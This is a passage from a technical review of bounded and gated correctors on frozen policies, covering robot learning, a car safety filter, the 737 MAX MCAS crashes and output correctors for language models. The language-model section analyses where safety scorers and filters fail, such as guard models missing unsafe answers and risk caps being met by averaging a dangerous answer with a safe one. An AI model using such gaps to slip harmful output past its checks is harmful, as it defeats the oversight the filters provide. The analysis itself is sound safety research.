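Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, offer another explanation for some of these results. They argue that the critic, rather than the corrector, is the bottleneck. If $\tilde r$ is the corrector's output before scaling, the critic receives $a = a_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tilde r$. By the chain rule,

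$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \tilde r} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}.$$

A tight bound can slow learning even when it allows the right action. With α at 0.1, the corrector gets a tenth of the learning signal it would get if its output were the whole action. The large base action also makes the correction's contribution hard for the critic to detect.

Their remedy is layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside each layer of the critic to a standard average and spread. On peg insertion, it roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the correction. In tests with bounds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the corrector failed almost completely at peg insertion without normalization, but performance was stable across all four bounds with it. Some of the harm from small bounds in the earlier sweep may therefore have come from the critic rather than from the limit on the size of the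 corrections.

Ma and colleagues also found that the critic must learn how the base policy performs before it can evaluate corrections. Before training, they ran the base policy alone for 20,000 steps and stored the data. Without this data, training on peg insertion failed.

Silver and colleagues had instead recommended first training the critic alone, with the corrector held fixed. In the newer study, using such a phase along with the stored data did not help and often slowed learning. The training algorithm, which Policy Decorator also uses, rewards randomness, and a corrector that starts with outputs of almost exactly zero has very little. The penalty for this lack of randomness was much larger than the task reward, and the critic learned to predict the penalty.

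With both changes, the corrector learned about five times as fast as earlier methods over six tasks, averaged over eight seeds. It reached 90% success at peg insertion about six times as fast as Policy Decorator. It used Policy Decorator's bounds but not its gradual introduction of the corrector, which Ma and colleagues now consider unnecessary. Gradual introduction seems to have made up for a poor critic. It is less clear whether the bound also does this, because the widest bound in their sweep was 0.4.

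### When the best action is far from the base proposal

All of these base policies learned from at least 25 demonstrations of the task. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, from August 2026, uses only one. Its base model, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model that never succeeded at the test tasks without a demonstration. After training on one, it usually approached the right objects in the right order but often fumbled the grasp. The team then froze the trained model and used MIDAS, the team's own method, to train a small network.

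The MIDAS network outputs the complete action instead of a bounded correction, so only the robot's command range limits it. The MIDAS paper objects to a fixed bound because it may put a good action out of reach, and because it allows the same maximum correction in every state, whether the base proposal is nearly right or badly wrong.

The tests used ten long household tasks from the LIBERO-Long benchmark and four from RoboCasa. Each figure is the average success rate over three training runs, with 50 test episodes per task. The RoboCasa averages leave out loading a dishwasher, at which every method scored zero.

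| Method | Limit on the correction | LIBERO-Long | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of one demonstration | No corrector | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| DICE-RL | 0.5 for each command | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| MIDAS | None beyond the command range | 91.2% | 89.3% |

On a real two-armed robot, five to six hours of practice per task raised average success on two tasks from 33.5% to 73.5%, with 15 test attempts at each.

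The most direct evidence that good actions can be far from the base policy's comes from one critical moment in a LIBERO-Long episode. Two rival methods that stay close to the base policy's range of actions failed there, with actions within 0.12 of the nearest sampled base action. The successful MIDAS action was 4.54 away. Each action in this system is a block of ten movements with seven commands each, or 70 numbers. If the distance uses the same scale as the commands, which run from −1 to 1, a bound of 0.03 on each number would allow a total shift of at most $0.03\sqrt{70} \approx 0.25$. A bound of 0.1 would allow 0.84, and 0.5 would allow 4.18. All three are too small to reach the action MIDAS chose, though a closer one might also have worked.

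The table suggests it often would. DICE-RL, which adds a correction with a fixed bound, came within two percentage points of MIDAS on LIBERO-Long and beat it on four of the ten tasks. Its lower RoboCasa average comes mostly from one task, placing a mug in a coffee machine and starting it. The published average and spread for that task imply that one training run reached 58% and the other two never succeeded. The team's explanation, which is unrelated to the bound, is that DICE-RL does not keep its rare successes in a separate store to learn from more often.

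No experiment in the paper adds a bound to MIDAS or removes one from DICE-RL. The results are therefore evidence against a small bound when the base policy is weak, but hardly evidence against fixed bounds in general. A bound of 0.5 is also much looser than the 0.03 used for cube stacking, since it lets the corrector change each command by up to half its full strength.

MIDAS shows that a corrector can learn without a small bound if it learns to copy the base policy's proposals before it practises. Its early attempts then stay close to behaviour that sometimes succeeds, which Policy Decorator achieves with the bound and gradual introduction. But a bound still applies after training, while nothing makes the MIDAS network keep copying the base policy. In a test on one task, removing the base proposal from the network's input made almost no difference to success. By then the network was choosing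 the actions more or less by itself, though it still relied on the frozen model to process the camera images.

### What success rates say about safety

These experiments measure task success, not safety. Policy Decorator gives a reward for completing the task, and MIDAS deducts a point for each block of movements until the task is done, which favours speed. Neither reward accounts for excessive force or near misses. A few tasks include a little safety in their definition of success, such as pushing a chair without tipping it over.

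A higher success rate matters for safety when failure is itself the hazard, as when a robot drops something heavy. But success rates don't measure how severe the failures are. A corrector that halved the number of failures but made the remaining ones violent would count as an improvement. The test samples are also small for judging safety. A corrector that succeeds in all 50 test episodes could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

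The best evidence in these studies that a bound improves how a policy behaves, and not just how often it succeeds, is smooth movement. Yuan and colleagues report that their corrected policies keep the base policy's smooth motion, whereas policies trained purely by reinforcement learning often move jerkily. They support this with videos rather than measurements of force or acceleration.

There is also evidence that corrections within the bound can do harm. Ma and colleagues added random noise to the base policy's actions while collecting the starting data. The noise had a typical size of 0.1, the usual bound for peg insertion, and training on that task failed completely. They also tried random pushes that kept the same direction throughout an episode, because the robot's inertia and friction filter out much of the noise that changes at every step. Peg insertion failed again. These pushes were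 larger, typically 0.2, so the test does not isolate the effect of keeping the direction constant, but the reason for trying them agrees with the drift calculation.

Success in familiar conditions may not carry over to new ones. In the MIDAS experiments, swapping the starting positions of two objects cut average success on five tasks from 88.7% to zero. The uncorrected base policy also fell to zero, from 38.9%, so the corrector had not caused the weakness. The corrector had made the system look much more reliable without removing that weakness.

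### A safe base with a capable corrector

In all the systems so far, the base policy is the capable part, and nobody has proved that it is safe. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, instead freeze a simple controller with a proof of safety and use an expressive neural network as the corrector to improve the controller's performance. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the combined system initially behaves like the safe controller.

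The corrector has no small bound on its output and could cancel the safe controller's command altogether. What limits it is a condition on the result. The safety proof relies on a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, a number that is zero when the system is at rest in its target state and grows with distance from it. Under the safe controller, $V$ falls at every step by at least some amount $d(x)$. The combined controller has to keep a fixed share $m$ of that fall:

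$$V(x_{\text{next}}) - V(x) \le -m\,d(x), \qquad 0 < m \le 1.$$

If the safe controller guarantees a fall of 10 and $m$ is 0.2, the combined controller must achieve a fall of at least 2. It must also respect the control limits and keep the system inside the region that the proof covers. If these conditions hold at every state in the region, the system returns to its target however large the corrections are. The required fall means that the system must keep moving towards its target, whereas the drift calculation had to rely on the assumption that deviations shrink.

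The program enforces the condition by restricting changes to the corrector's weights. It computes an ordinary training update and uses recent trial updates to estimate how changes in the weights affect safety. It then chooses the update closest to the ordinary one that is safe under a pessimistic version of that estimate. It tests the resulting controller in trial runs, and if any run breaks the condition, it makes the estimate more pessimistic and tries again. The corrector therefore learns only as much of a harmful update as the condition allows.

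Cao and colleagues tested this on a simulated mass moving along a line, with limits on its position, speed and the force applied. They trained the corrector to imitate a deliberately bad controller, which was aggressive and erratic and could not bring the mass safely to rest from many starting states. The corrector moved towards that controller's behaviour but kept the safe controller's ability to bring the mass to rest. In a simpler test, a network had to fit a curve that in places exceeded 1.4 in magnitude, while keeping its own output within that limit. With the method, the network followed the curve and flattened out at the limit. An ordinary penalty for exceeding the limit did not prevent violations.

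The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the proof. The proof requires the condition to hold at every state in the region, but the program can check only a finite set of trial runs. In the curve test, it checked 64 points. Two numbers describe the state of the mass on a line, so a modest set of runs can cover it well. A robot with cameras has far more possible states, so the tests could easily miss a dangerous one. The method is also conservative, because it only combines updates it has already tried and does not search for new directions that would be both safe and useful.

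It also needs a base controller with a known Lyapunov function. Engineers can compute one for a mass on a line, but nobody has one for a vision-language-action model handing someone a knife. A designer who wants this kind of guarantee must start with a base simple enough to prove safe, and the corrector must then learn most of the skill a large pretrained model would have provided.

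## Correctors whose authority rises and falls during use

Some designers add a gate that keeps the corrector inactive while the system works well and gives it authority when something goes wrong. This protects normal behaviour better than a fixed bound alone, but it adds a new way to fail, because the signal that opens the gate can be wrong.

### A gain that follows performance

The fault-recovery controller that Jayasinghe and colleagues published in February 2026 borrows from the cerebellum, the part of the brain that makes fast corrections to movement. Before deployment, the frozen policy runs on a healthy simulated robot, and the program records how each joint moves through a stride. During use, the program compares each joint with the matching point in the recording. It also turns the joint measurements into 2,500 numbers, using a fixed random matrix, and keeps two running averages of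 them, with time constants of 0.03 and 0.3 seconds. The difference between these averages, Φ, responds to recent changes. The correction is

$$r_t = g_t\,(W_{\text{fast}} + W_{\text{slow}})\,\Phi_t.$$

Only the weights $W$ learn. If a joint lags behind the recording, the program changes the weights to push it forward. The fast weights learn 25 times as quickly as the slow ones and then fade, while the slow ones keep corrections the robot needs for longer. The program caps the length of the whole correction and also clips each joint's correction at 0.15.

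The gain $g_t$ sets how much of the correction reaches the motors. It follows the rule

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \kappa\,[\bar R_t < R^* - \delta] - \lambda g_t,$$

where $\bar R_t$ is a running average of the reward, $R^*$ is the best performance so far and δ is a tolerance. The bracket equals 1 when performance is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For illustration, take κ = 0.02 and λ = 0.05, and suppose that performance stays below the threshold for 50 steps and then recovers.

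| Step | Performance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls below the threshold | 0 |
| 10 | Below | 0.16 |
| 20 | Below | 0.26 |
| 50 | Recovers | 0.37 |
| 60 | Normal | 0.22 |
| 70 | Normal | 0.13 |
| 100 | Normal | 0.03 |

The gain cannot exceed κ/λ = 0.4, the level at which the decay cancels the increase, no matter how long the fault lasts. After recovery, the gain halves about every 14 steps.

The rule raises the gain whenever performance is low, even if the corrector caused the drop. If a bad correction makes the robot stumble, the reward falls, the gain rises and the bad correction grows. The caps still limit the correction's size, but the gate no longer protects the robot from it. The rule also needs an accurate reward signal. A simulator provides the exact reward, but a real robot has to estimate it from sensors, and a broken sensor could raise the gain when the robot is working normally.

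Under a lasting fault, the gain decays once the correction restores performance, and performance then drops again, so the robot tends to hover near the threshold. Jayasinghe and colleagues therefore add a step called consolidation, which copies a stable correction into a fixed adapter and lets the corrector return to zero. In their tests, they consolidated the correction for each fault separately and then switched the corrector off. But they intend consolidation to free the corrector for future faults, and each further round could add another correction as large as the cap. The cap would then no longer limit how far the robot can depart from its original policy.

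### Results with simulated faults

The tests used simulated walking and running robots, with faults that were absent from the base policy's training. Each figure is the average total reward over 30 episodes, three for each of ten random seeds. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot with six motors, simulated in two dimensions.

| Robot and fault | Frozen policy alone | With the corrector | Corrector without the adaptive gate |
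|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weaker motors | 3,612 | 7,239 | 5,843 |
| HalfCheetah, more joint damping | 5,093 | 7,502 | 7,116 |
| HalfCheetah, more ground friction | 11,958 | 19,517 | 18,973 |
| Humanoid, weaker motors | 8,168 | 13,981 | Not reported |

When HalfCheetah's motors are weak, the adaptive gate accounts for 38% of the improvement. With the other two faults it accounts for only 16% and 7%, and its effect is small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the recovery comes from the correction itself. A better reason to use the gate is that it protects a healthy robot. With no fault, adding the corrector changed HalfCheetah's average reward by less than 0.5%. That test used a version of the gate that compares the reward with a baseline recorded in advance on a healthy robot.

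A competing policy that was trained on simulated faults and estimates which fault is present scored slightly higher with weak motors, at 7,548. But on a four-legged robot with the same kind of fault, it scored 3,128, well below the 4,542 that the frozen policy scored alone. Training on faults in advance seems to work well for some robots and badly for others.

Under some of the most severe faults, the humanoid did worse with the corrector than with the frozen policy alone. The gain rule helps least in those cases because poor performance keeps the gain high. Jayasinghe and colleagues saw no runaway growth in the weights, but they state that they provide no formal stability guarantee.

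### Blocking corrections that oppose the base action

The rule that stops this corrector from opposing the base action is a direction gate. The program multiplies the base action $a$ and the correction $r$ joint by joint and adds up the products. If the sum, $a \cdot r$, is negative, it suppresses the correction. Any correction that passes satisfies

$$\|a + r\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + 2\,a \cdot r + \|r\|^2 \ge \|a\|^2,$$

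so the combined command is never smaller than the base command. A corrector that acts on a single motor can therefore never slow it, even if the base policy is driving it towards someone.

With several joints, a correction can pass the gate while opposing the base action at some of them, because the gate tests only the sum of the products across joints. A correction of (−0.10, 0.12) to a base action of (0.8, 0.8) gives −0.08 + 0.096 = 0.016, so it passes even though it opposes the base action at the first joint.

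*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, March 2026) presents a softer version, the Stability Alignment Gate. The gate checks each joint separately and weakens a correction that opposes the base action, instead of always removing it. With a factor of 0.2, for example, a correction of −0.10 to a command of 0.8 becomes −0.02. The paper proves that the gate leaves assisting corrections unchanged and never increases opposition to the base action. It also notes that this result concerns agreement with the base policy and does not prove stability.

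The researchers added the limits one at a time to a corrector on a simulated four-legged robot to find out which ones matter. In the middle of each run, ground friction rose to 2.1 times its normal value, and the run ended 4,500 steps later. The table gives the average number of steps, over 30 trials, that the robot took to regain half of its lost reward.

| Limits in place | 1,000 features | 2,500 features | 10,000 features |
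|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 or more | 4,500 or more | 4,500 or more |
| Size limit | 3,751 | 3,834 | 777 |
| Size limit and direction gate | 451 | 448 | 489 |
| The same, with a gain that follows performance | 400 | 409 | 448 |
| The same, with extra gain for joints that keep lagging | 201 | 189 | 339 |

The direction gate made the largest difference for the two smaller correctors. Once it was in place, making the corrector larger did not help. Adding the gain that follows performance saved about 40 more steps, much less than the variation between trials. In a second test, where the robot became 15% heavier, removing the direction gate from the complete system lengthened recovery from 168 steps to 3,367.

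So the limit that helps recovery most would also hinder a safety corrector most. These experiments were unlikely to reveal that problem, because Jayasinghe and colleagues assume that the base action still broadly stabilises the robot after the change, and in a walking task a correction that opposes such an action usually makes things worse. Measuring the problem would require a base policy that sometimes commands harmful actions and a corrector that recognises them.

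The direction test can also misjudge which corrections oppose the base policy, because the robot's commands are target positions for its joints rather than directions of movement. Suppose a joint is at 0.5 and the base policy sends it down to 0.3. A correction of −0.1 would move the joint further down, yet the gate weakens this correction because −0.1 and 0.3 have opposite signs. A correction of +0.1, which reduces the movement, passes in full. Jayasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a "coordinate-dependent sign heuristic".

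Their gain rule differs from the earlier one too. The gain depends on the share of the lost performance that the robot has yet to regain:

$$\frac{J^* - \bar J}{J^* - J_{\min}},$$

where $J^*$ is normal performance, $\bar J$ is current performance and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest level since the trouble began. At the lowest point the share is 1, whether the robot has lost 5% of its performance or 80%, so a minor fault opens the gate as wide as a major one. If the corrector is making matters worse, $J_{\min}$ falls along with $\bar J$ and the share stays at 1.

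On a real robot arm with weakened motor commands, average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps with the corrector. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten trials and recovery times varied by about 200 steps in both conditions. The corrector sped up recovery from faults that the frozen policy could survive, but in simulation, faults severe enough to defeat the frozen policy also defeated the corrected one.

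### A filter that can override the base action

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a corrector that can oppose the base policy as strongly as necessary. The base models are frozen policies for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The required gap is 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, or 33 metres at 20 metres per second.

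Every tenth of a second, the filter predicts where a proposed action would put the car. It uses up to eight models, which combine two vehicle masses, two road slopes and two levels of engine and brake response. It picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the gap above the requirement plus a margin in every model it is using. Harder braking always makes this condition easier to meet, so the filter changes commands only towards braking. It can turn full acceleration into full braking, and if it finds no acceptable action, it applies full braking.

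Zhou and colleagues set the margin by conformal calibration. They collected 500 transitions under normal conditions, measured the prediction error on each, and chose the value that about 90% of the errors stayed within. This gave a margin of 0.092, or about 9 centimetres of extra gap. The static filter keeps this margin, while the adaptive filter raises it when errors over the last 100 predictions have been larger, but never lowers it below 0.092.

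An episode counted as safe if the car never collided and always kept the required gap. The table gives the number of safe episodes in two experiments.

| Filter | Safe episodes of 180 | Safe episodes of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1,001 |
| Static, margin 0.092 | 144 | 2,133 |
| Static, margin 0.166 | 149 | Not included |
| Adaptive | 161 | 2,262 |
| Fixed rule on how fast the gap may shrink | 170 | 2,375 |

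Without a filter, 904 of the 2,400 episodes ended in a collision. Every filter, even a simple one, prevented all collisions. The filters differed in how often the car followed too closely.

The increase from 144 to 149 came from using a larger fixed margin and requiring the filter to always include the model used for calibration. Adapting the margin during use raised the number to 161. But a well-chosen fixed margin may do just as well. In a separate set of 180 episodes, a fixed margin that Zhou and colleagues had tuned on other data gave 162 safe episodes and the adaptive filter gave 158, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

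The most successful filter had a fixed rule that allowed the spare distance to shrink by at most 20% per step in all eight models. It intervened on 8.0% of steps, compared with 6.6% for the adaptive filter, but its corrections were slightly smaller on average and the ride was smoother. It probably did better because it started braking before the gap was nearly used up. The adaptive filter took about a fifth less computing time.

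The adaptive filter reacts late because it learns only from past errors. Its calibration model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. When that car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it slows by 0.4 metres per second in each step, and the prediction error jumps to about 0.4, more than four times the original margin. The filter sets its margin at the 90th percentile of the last 100 errors, so about ten errors must be large before the margin moves, which takes a second. It also updates only every ten steps. In one test scenario, the car ahead braked for only two seconds.

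The 90% figure also does not cover a whole drive. In one check of the static filter, errors stayed within the margin on 97% of separately collected single steps, but at least one error exceeded it in every one of the 120 test drives, each 500 steps long. Full authority to brake is also not always enough. In the 180-episode experiment, the adaptive filter used emergency braking on 1,241 of 90,000 steps, and on 808 of those even full braking could not meet the predicted requirement.

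### MCAS and the limit on each activation

MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was much like these gated correctors. It was inactive in normal flight and acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the wing met the air at a steep angle. Each of its corrections also had a limit. According to the FAA, the aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on the previous model, which made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft approached a stall. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

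KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, describes how this gate opened by mistake. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure the angle of the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the accident flight, the two readings differed by about 21 degrees from take-off until the end of the recording.

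Each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, according to investigation findings that AirInsight reproduces. The stabiliser's full range is 17.1 degrees, so seven full activations would move it from one end to the other. For most of the flight the crew kept returning it to a little more than 5 degrees from its nose-down end. From there, two full activations with no response from the pilots would have moved it almost to that end.

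The flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. At 2.5 degrees each, 26 commands would add up to 65 degrees, almost four times the stabiliser's full range. The pilots interrupted or reversed most of this movement, but in about the last minute their inputs became shorter than the automatic ones, and the stabiliser moved almost to its nose-down limit. All 189 people on board died. The second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157.

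KNKT explains that the five-second reset relied on pilots using the trim switches to return the aircraft completely to balance. If they undid only part of the movement, the next activation started from a worse position. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and so its simulator tests covered neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations. The Lion Air crew had to deal with more than two dozen activations.

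The 737 also had a direction gate. When a pilot pulls the control column back to raise the nose, a switch normally stops the stabiliser from moving the nose down. MCAS was supposed to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active. The gate would have blocked the faulty commands in the Lion Air crash, but it would also have blocked MCAS in the situations it was built for. A safety corrector for a robot has the same problem. It must be able to oppose the base policy, so a wrong signal can make it do so when the policy is right.

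On the aircraft's previous flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of the same sensor fault. The captain stopped it with a separate switch that cut power to the stabiliser motor and that MCAS could not override. When he later restored power, the nose dropped again, so he cut it a second time, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. But he did not record in the maintenance log that he had cut the power, and the next crew took off with the fault still there. A base policy running alone has no equivalent of that captain, so another program or a person has to monitor the combined system and be able to disconnect the corrector.

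After the crashes, the FAA required that safety following a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure. The revised MCAS ignores its sensors when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, so the Lion Air fault would not have triggered it. An MCAS event ends only when the airflow angle has returned to a low value, and the limit on the stabiliser's movement is measured from a reference position, regardless of how many commands MCAS has issued. A learned corrector could have equivalent limits: a second signal that must agree before the gate opens, and a cap on the total correction that resets only when the system has returned to normal. Consolidation would need a similar cap, measured from the original policy, because otherwise the corrector's limit would reset with each new adapter.

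## Correcting what a language model reads and writes

An engineer can measure a correction to a motor command in the same units as the command, but text has no such unit. Inserting "not" can reverse a piece of medical advice, while rewriting the whole paragraph may leave the advice unchanged. Limits on logits do put a number on each correction, but most designers of text correctors instead restrict what the corrector may do. The least restricted correctors write the final answer themselves, while others can only choose among the base model's proposals or add to the text it reads.

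### Rewriting the whole answer

Aligner, from 2024, is a rewriter. To train it, Ji and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They collected about 27,000 questions and generated answers with open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna.
2. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revised the answers according to written principles. They left an answer unchanged if it already met the principles.
3. The corrector first trained to copy original answers.
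4. It then trained on the revised answers, which taught it when and how to depart from the original.

If $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the corrected one, the combined system produces $y_c$ with probability

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y_o} \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x),$$

where π is the base model and μ the corrector. Training only adjusts μ, and the learned habit of copying is all that keeps $y_c$ close to $y_o$.

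A corrector with 7 billion parameters made GPT-4's answers 17.5% more helpful and 26.9% more harmless, averaged over two sets of test questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. These figures compare corrected answers with the originals, so they do not give the share of harmful answers before or after correction. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, reliability fell by 1.2%. The corrector helped less with Llama 2 70B, which had already had thorough safety training. On HarmfulQA, it made that model's answers 4.1% more harmless but 6.6% less helpful.

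Part of the gain in helpfulness came from the corrector adding information when GPT-4 had declined some questions it could have answered safely. A limit that only allowed changes towards refusal would have prevented these corrections. Without such a limit, the corrector can also replace a refusal that was right.

### Rewriting as the base model writes

*Stream Aligner*, by Lou, Ji and colleagues, corrects an answer one sentence at a time. The base model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the software adds the result to the answer. The base model then writes the next sentence, continuing from the corrected text. The cycle repeats until the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches its maximum length.

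The system can fix a mistake before later sentences build on it, which matters most in mathematics. A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on mathematics problems by 3.5%, and one with 70 billion did barely better after 15 rounds. Most of the skill seems to come from the base model, which gets another chance to reason from a correct step.

For ordinary questions, Lou and colleagues paired a corrector of 2 billion parameters with Llama 2 70B. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, helpfulness rose by up to 41.2% and harmlessness by up to 36.0%. After many rounds harmlessness kept rising, but helpfulness fell because the answers became wordy.

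The limit on each step does not limit the total change, as with small corrections to a robot's actions. In an answer of 20 sentences, the corrector can replace all 20.

The Detoxifier corrects the prompt as well as the output. Shang, Cheng and colleagues describe it in *From Chaos to Cure* as reshaping the base model's output distribution, which it does by rewriting text, much as Aligner does. They noticed that a language model tends to continue an abusive prompt with more abuse, so their billion-parameter corrector replaces toxic words in the prompt and then revises the base model's continuation to fit the cleaned version.

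To make training examples, Shang and colleagues located toxic phrases of up to three tokens and had ChatGPT replace them. The edited opening had to score at most 0.2 for toxicity and at least 0.8 for similarity to the original. These thresholds restrict only the training examples. No program applies them to what the corrector writes in use, so they do not bound its corrections. The method also adjusts token probabilities while the corrector writes, by discarding any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. This keeps the text coherent but does not exclude toxic tokens that are likely enough.

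The test measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For Llama 2 7B, this rate fell from 59.4% to 5.9% on randomly chosen prompts, and from 96.1% to 26.2% on highly toxic ones. The continuations stayed about as relevant to the prompt as before and scored better for fluency, and the model kept its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But no continuation was longer than 20 tokens, so the experiment shows little about the downsides of rewriting long answers.

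### Choosing among the base model's tokens

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, limit the corrector to choosing. Their Residual Alignment Model multiplies the base model's probability for each token, $P(y)$, by the probability a small corrector gives it, $Q(y)$, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

$$p(y) = \frac{P(y)\,Q(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,Q(y')}.$$

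In practice, the software takes several candidate tokens from the base model and picks one at random, weighted by $Q$. The candidates come only from the most likely tokens, which together hold about 95% of the base model's probability. A token outside this group cannot appear, however highly the corrector scores it. The two models must share a vocabulary. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their base models before freezing them.

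Small correctors have a second limit. If the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ exceeds 0.1 nats, the software ignores the corrector and takes a token directly from the base model. The aim is to guard against a poor corrector, but the rule also blocks the largest repairs. Suppose that the base model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.9. The divergence stays within 0.1 only if the corrector gives the same token at least about 0.72. The formula then gives a combined probability of at least

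$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.72}{0.9 \times 0.72 + 0.1 \times 0.28} \approx 0.96,$$

which is higher than before. If the corrector objects more strongly, the software ignores it and the probability stays at 0.9. This corrector can therefore influence close decisions but cannot stop the base model from writing something it strongly favours.

Even so, it improved the answers. The table shows results for base models that had already been trained on human preferences. Each figure is the system's win rate against reference answers, as a percentage, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length. Liu and colleagues trained the rewriter, a version of Aligner, at the same size as their own corrector, with 1 billion parameters for Llama and 3 billion for Qwen.

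| Base model and measure | Base model alone | With a rewriter | With the Residual Alignment Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 68.0 | 55.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 73.1 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, helpfulness | 74.5 | 60.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, harmlessness | 71.4 | 62.3 | 74.8 |

With only 300 test prompts, the smallest gains could be due to chance. The damage done by the rewriter is harder to dismiss, although the designers of a rival method made the comparison. They think the rewriter did damage because it was trained on answers people had rejected and then had to revise much better ones. Another likely reason is that a rewriter's changes are only as good as the small model's writing, whereas the chooser leaves the writing to the large model.

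### Choosing among whole answers

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, apply the same idea to complete answers and add a cap on estimated risk. The software starts with a set of candidate answers and a fixed refusal. It scores each candidate for helpfulness and risk, usually by asking the base model whether the answer is good and whether it is potentially harmful. Each score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes". Let $M_i$ be candidate $i$'s helpfulness score minus the refusal's, and $\Delta_i$ its risk score minus the refusal's. The software then finds the probabilities $\pi_i$ that solve

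$$\max_\pi \sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i \le T,$$

and draws one answer with those probabilities. If nothing satisfies the cap $T$, it returns the refusal. Plain best-of-n selection has neither the cap nor the refusal.

The method comes with a guarantee for imperfect risk scores. Suppose that every score is within ε of the true value. Each $\Delta_i$ is the difference of two scores, so it can be wrong by at most 2ε. If the software enforces a cap of $T - 2\varepsilon$ on the estimates, the true average is at most

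$$(T - 2\varepsilon) + 2\varepsilon = T.$$

The proof is sound, but it relies on the demanding assumption that the error bound holds for every candidate, including answers to prompts designed to fool the scorer. If the scorer gives an answer a 1% chance of being harmful and the true figure is 90%, the error on the logarithmic scale is ln 90, or about 4.5, and the cap has to come down by 9. Such errors are not rare. In one experiment, Llama Guard 3, the guard model that supplied the risk scores, missed 42% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe.

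The guarantee also applies only to the average over the mixture, not to each answer in it. Because the scores are logarithms, a very safe answer can offset a very dangerous one. If a refusal has an estimated 1% chance of harm and two candidates have 90% and 0.01%, the candidates' values of Δ are about 4.5 and −4.6. A mixture that picks each candidate half the time has an average just below zero, so it meets a cap of $T = 0$ even though the user gets the answer with a 90% chance of harm half the time.

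On SORRY-Bench, which pairs each of 440 unsafe requests with 16 human-labelled answers, a cap of zero with Llama Guard's scores still gave an unsafe answer 39.7% of the time, although that cap seems to imply the system is no riskier than a refusal. Lowering the cap to −2 reduced this to 15.5%. The refusal has a Δ of zero, so it doesn't meet the −2 cap, and the cap is therefore better treated as a setting to tune than as a statement about acceptable risk.

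When a base model scored the answers itself, the results depended heavily on the model. The table gives the expected percentage of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench. The alternatives rank answers by the model's estimate of how likely or how correct they are.

| Scoring model | Best alternative | Safety Game |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 16.7 |
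| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0 | 41.5 |

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the failure with the smallest model to badly calibrated scores. With GPT-OSS-20B, the best alternative was safer because it nearly always picked a curt refusal.

They also compared Safety Game with simpler rules that use the same Llama Guard scores. Safety Game picked a safe answer for 419 of the 440 requests. Discarding answers above a risk threshold and then taking the most helpful one did so for at most 338 according to the paper's text, or 392 according to its table. Taking the answer with the lowest estimated risk did so for 436. The optimization gave up a little safety but made the refusals more informative, with an average score of 2.11 on a three-point scale compared with 1.99.

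The system was only slightly less helpful on everyday requests. In a test of 100 ordinary or borderline prompts, it fell back on the refusal three times. On the 50 ordinary prompts, its answers beat a reference answer 93% of the time, compared with 97% when the software chose candidates for helpfulness alone.

### One prompt through a rewriter and a chooser

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh give the example of someone who asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. One possible answer is to mix two cleaning products, which would release a toxic gas. Another is a warning not to try. The best is to use baking soda and vinegar.

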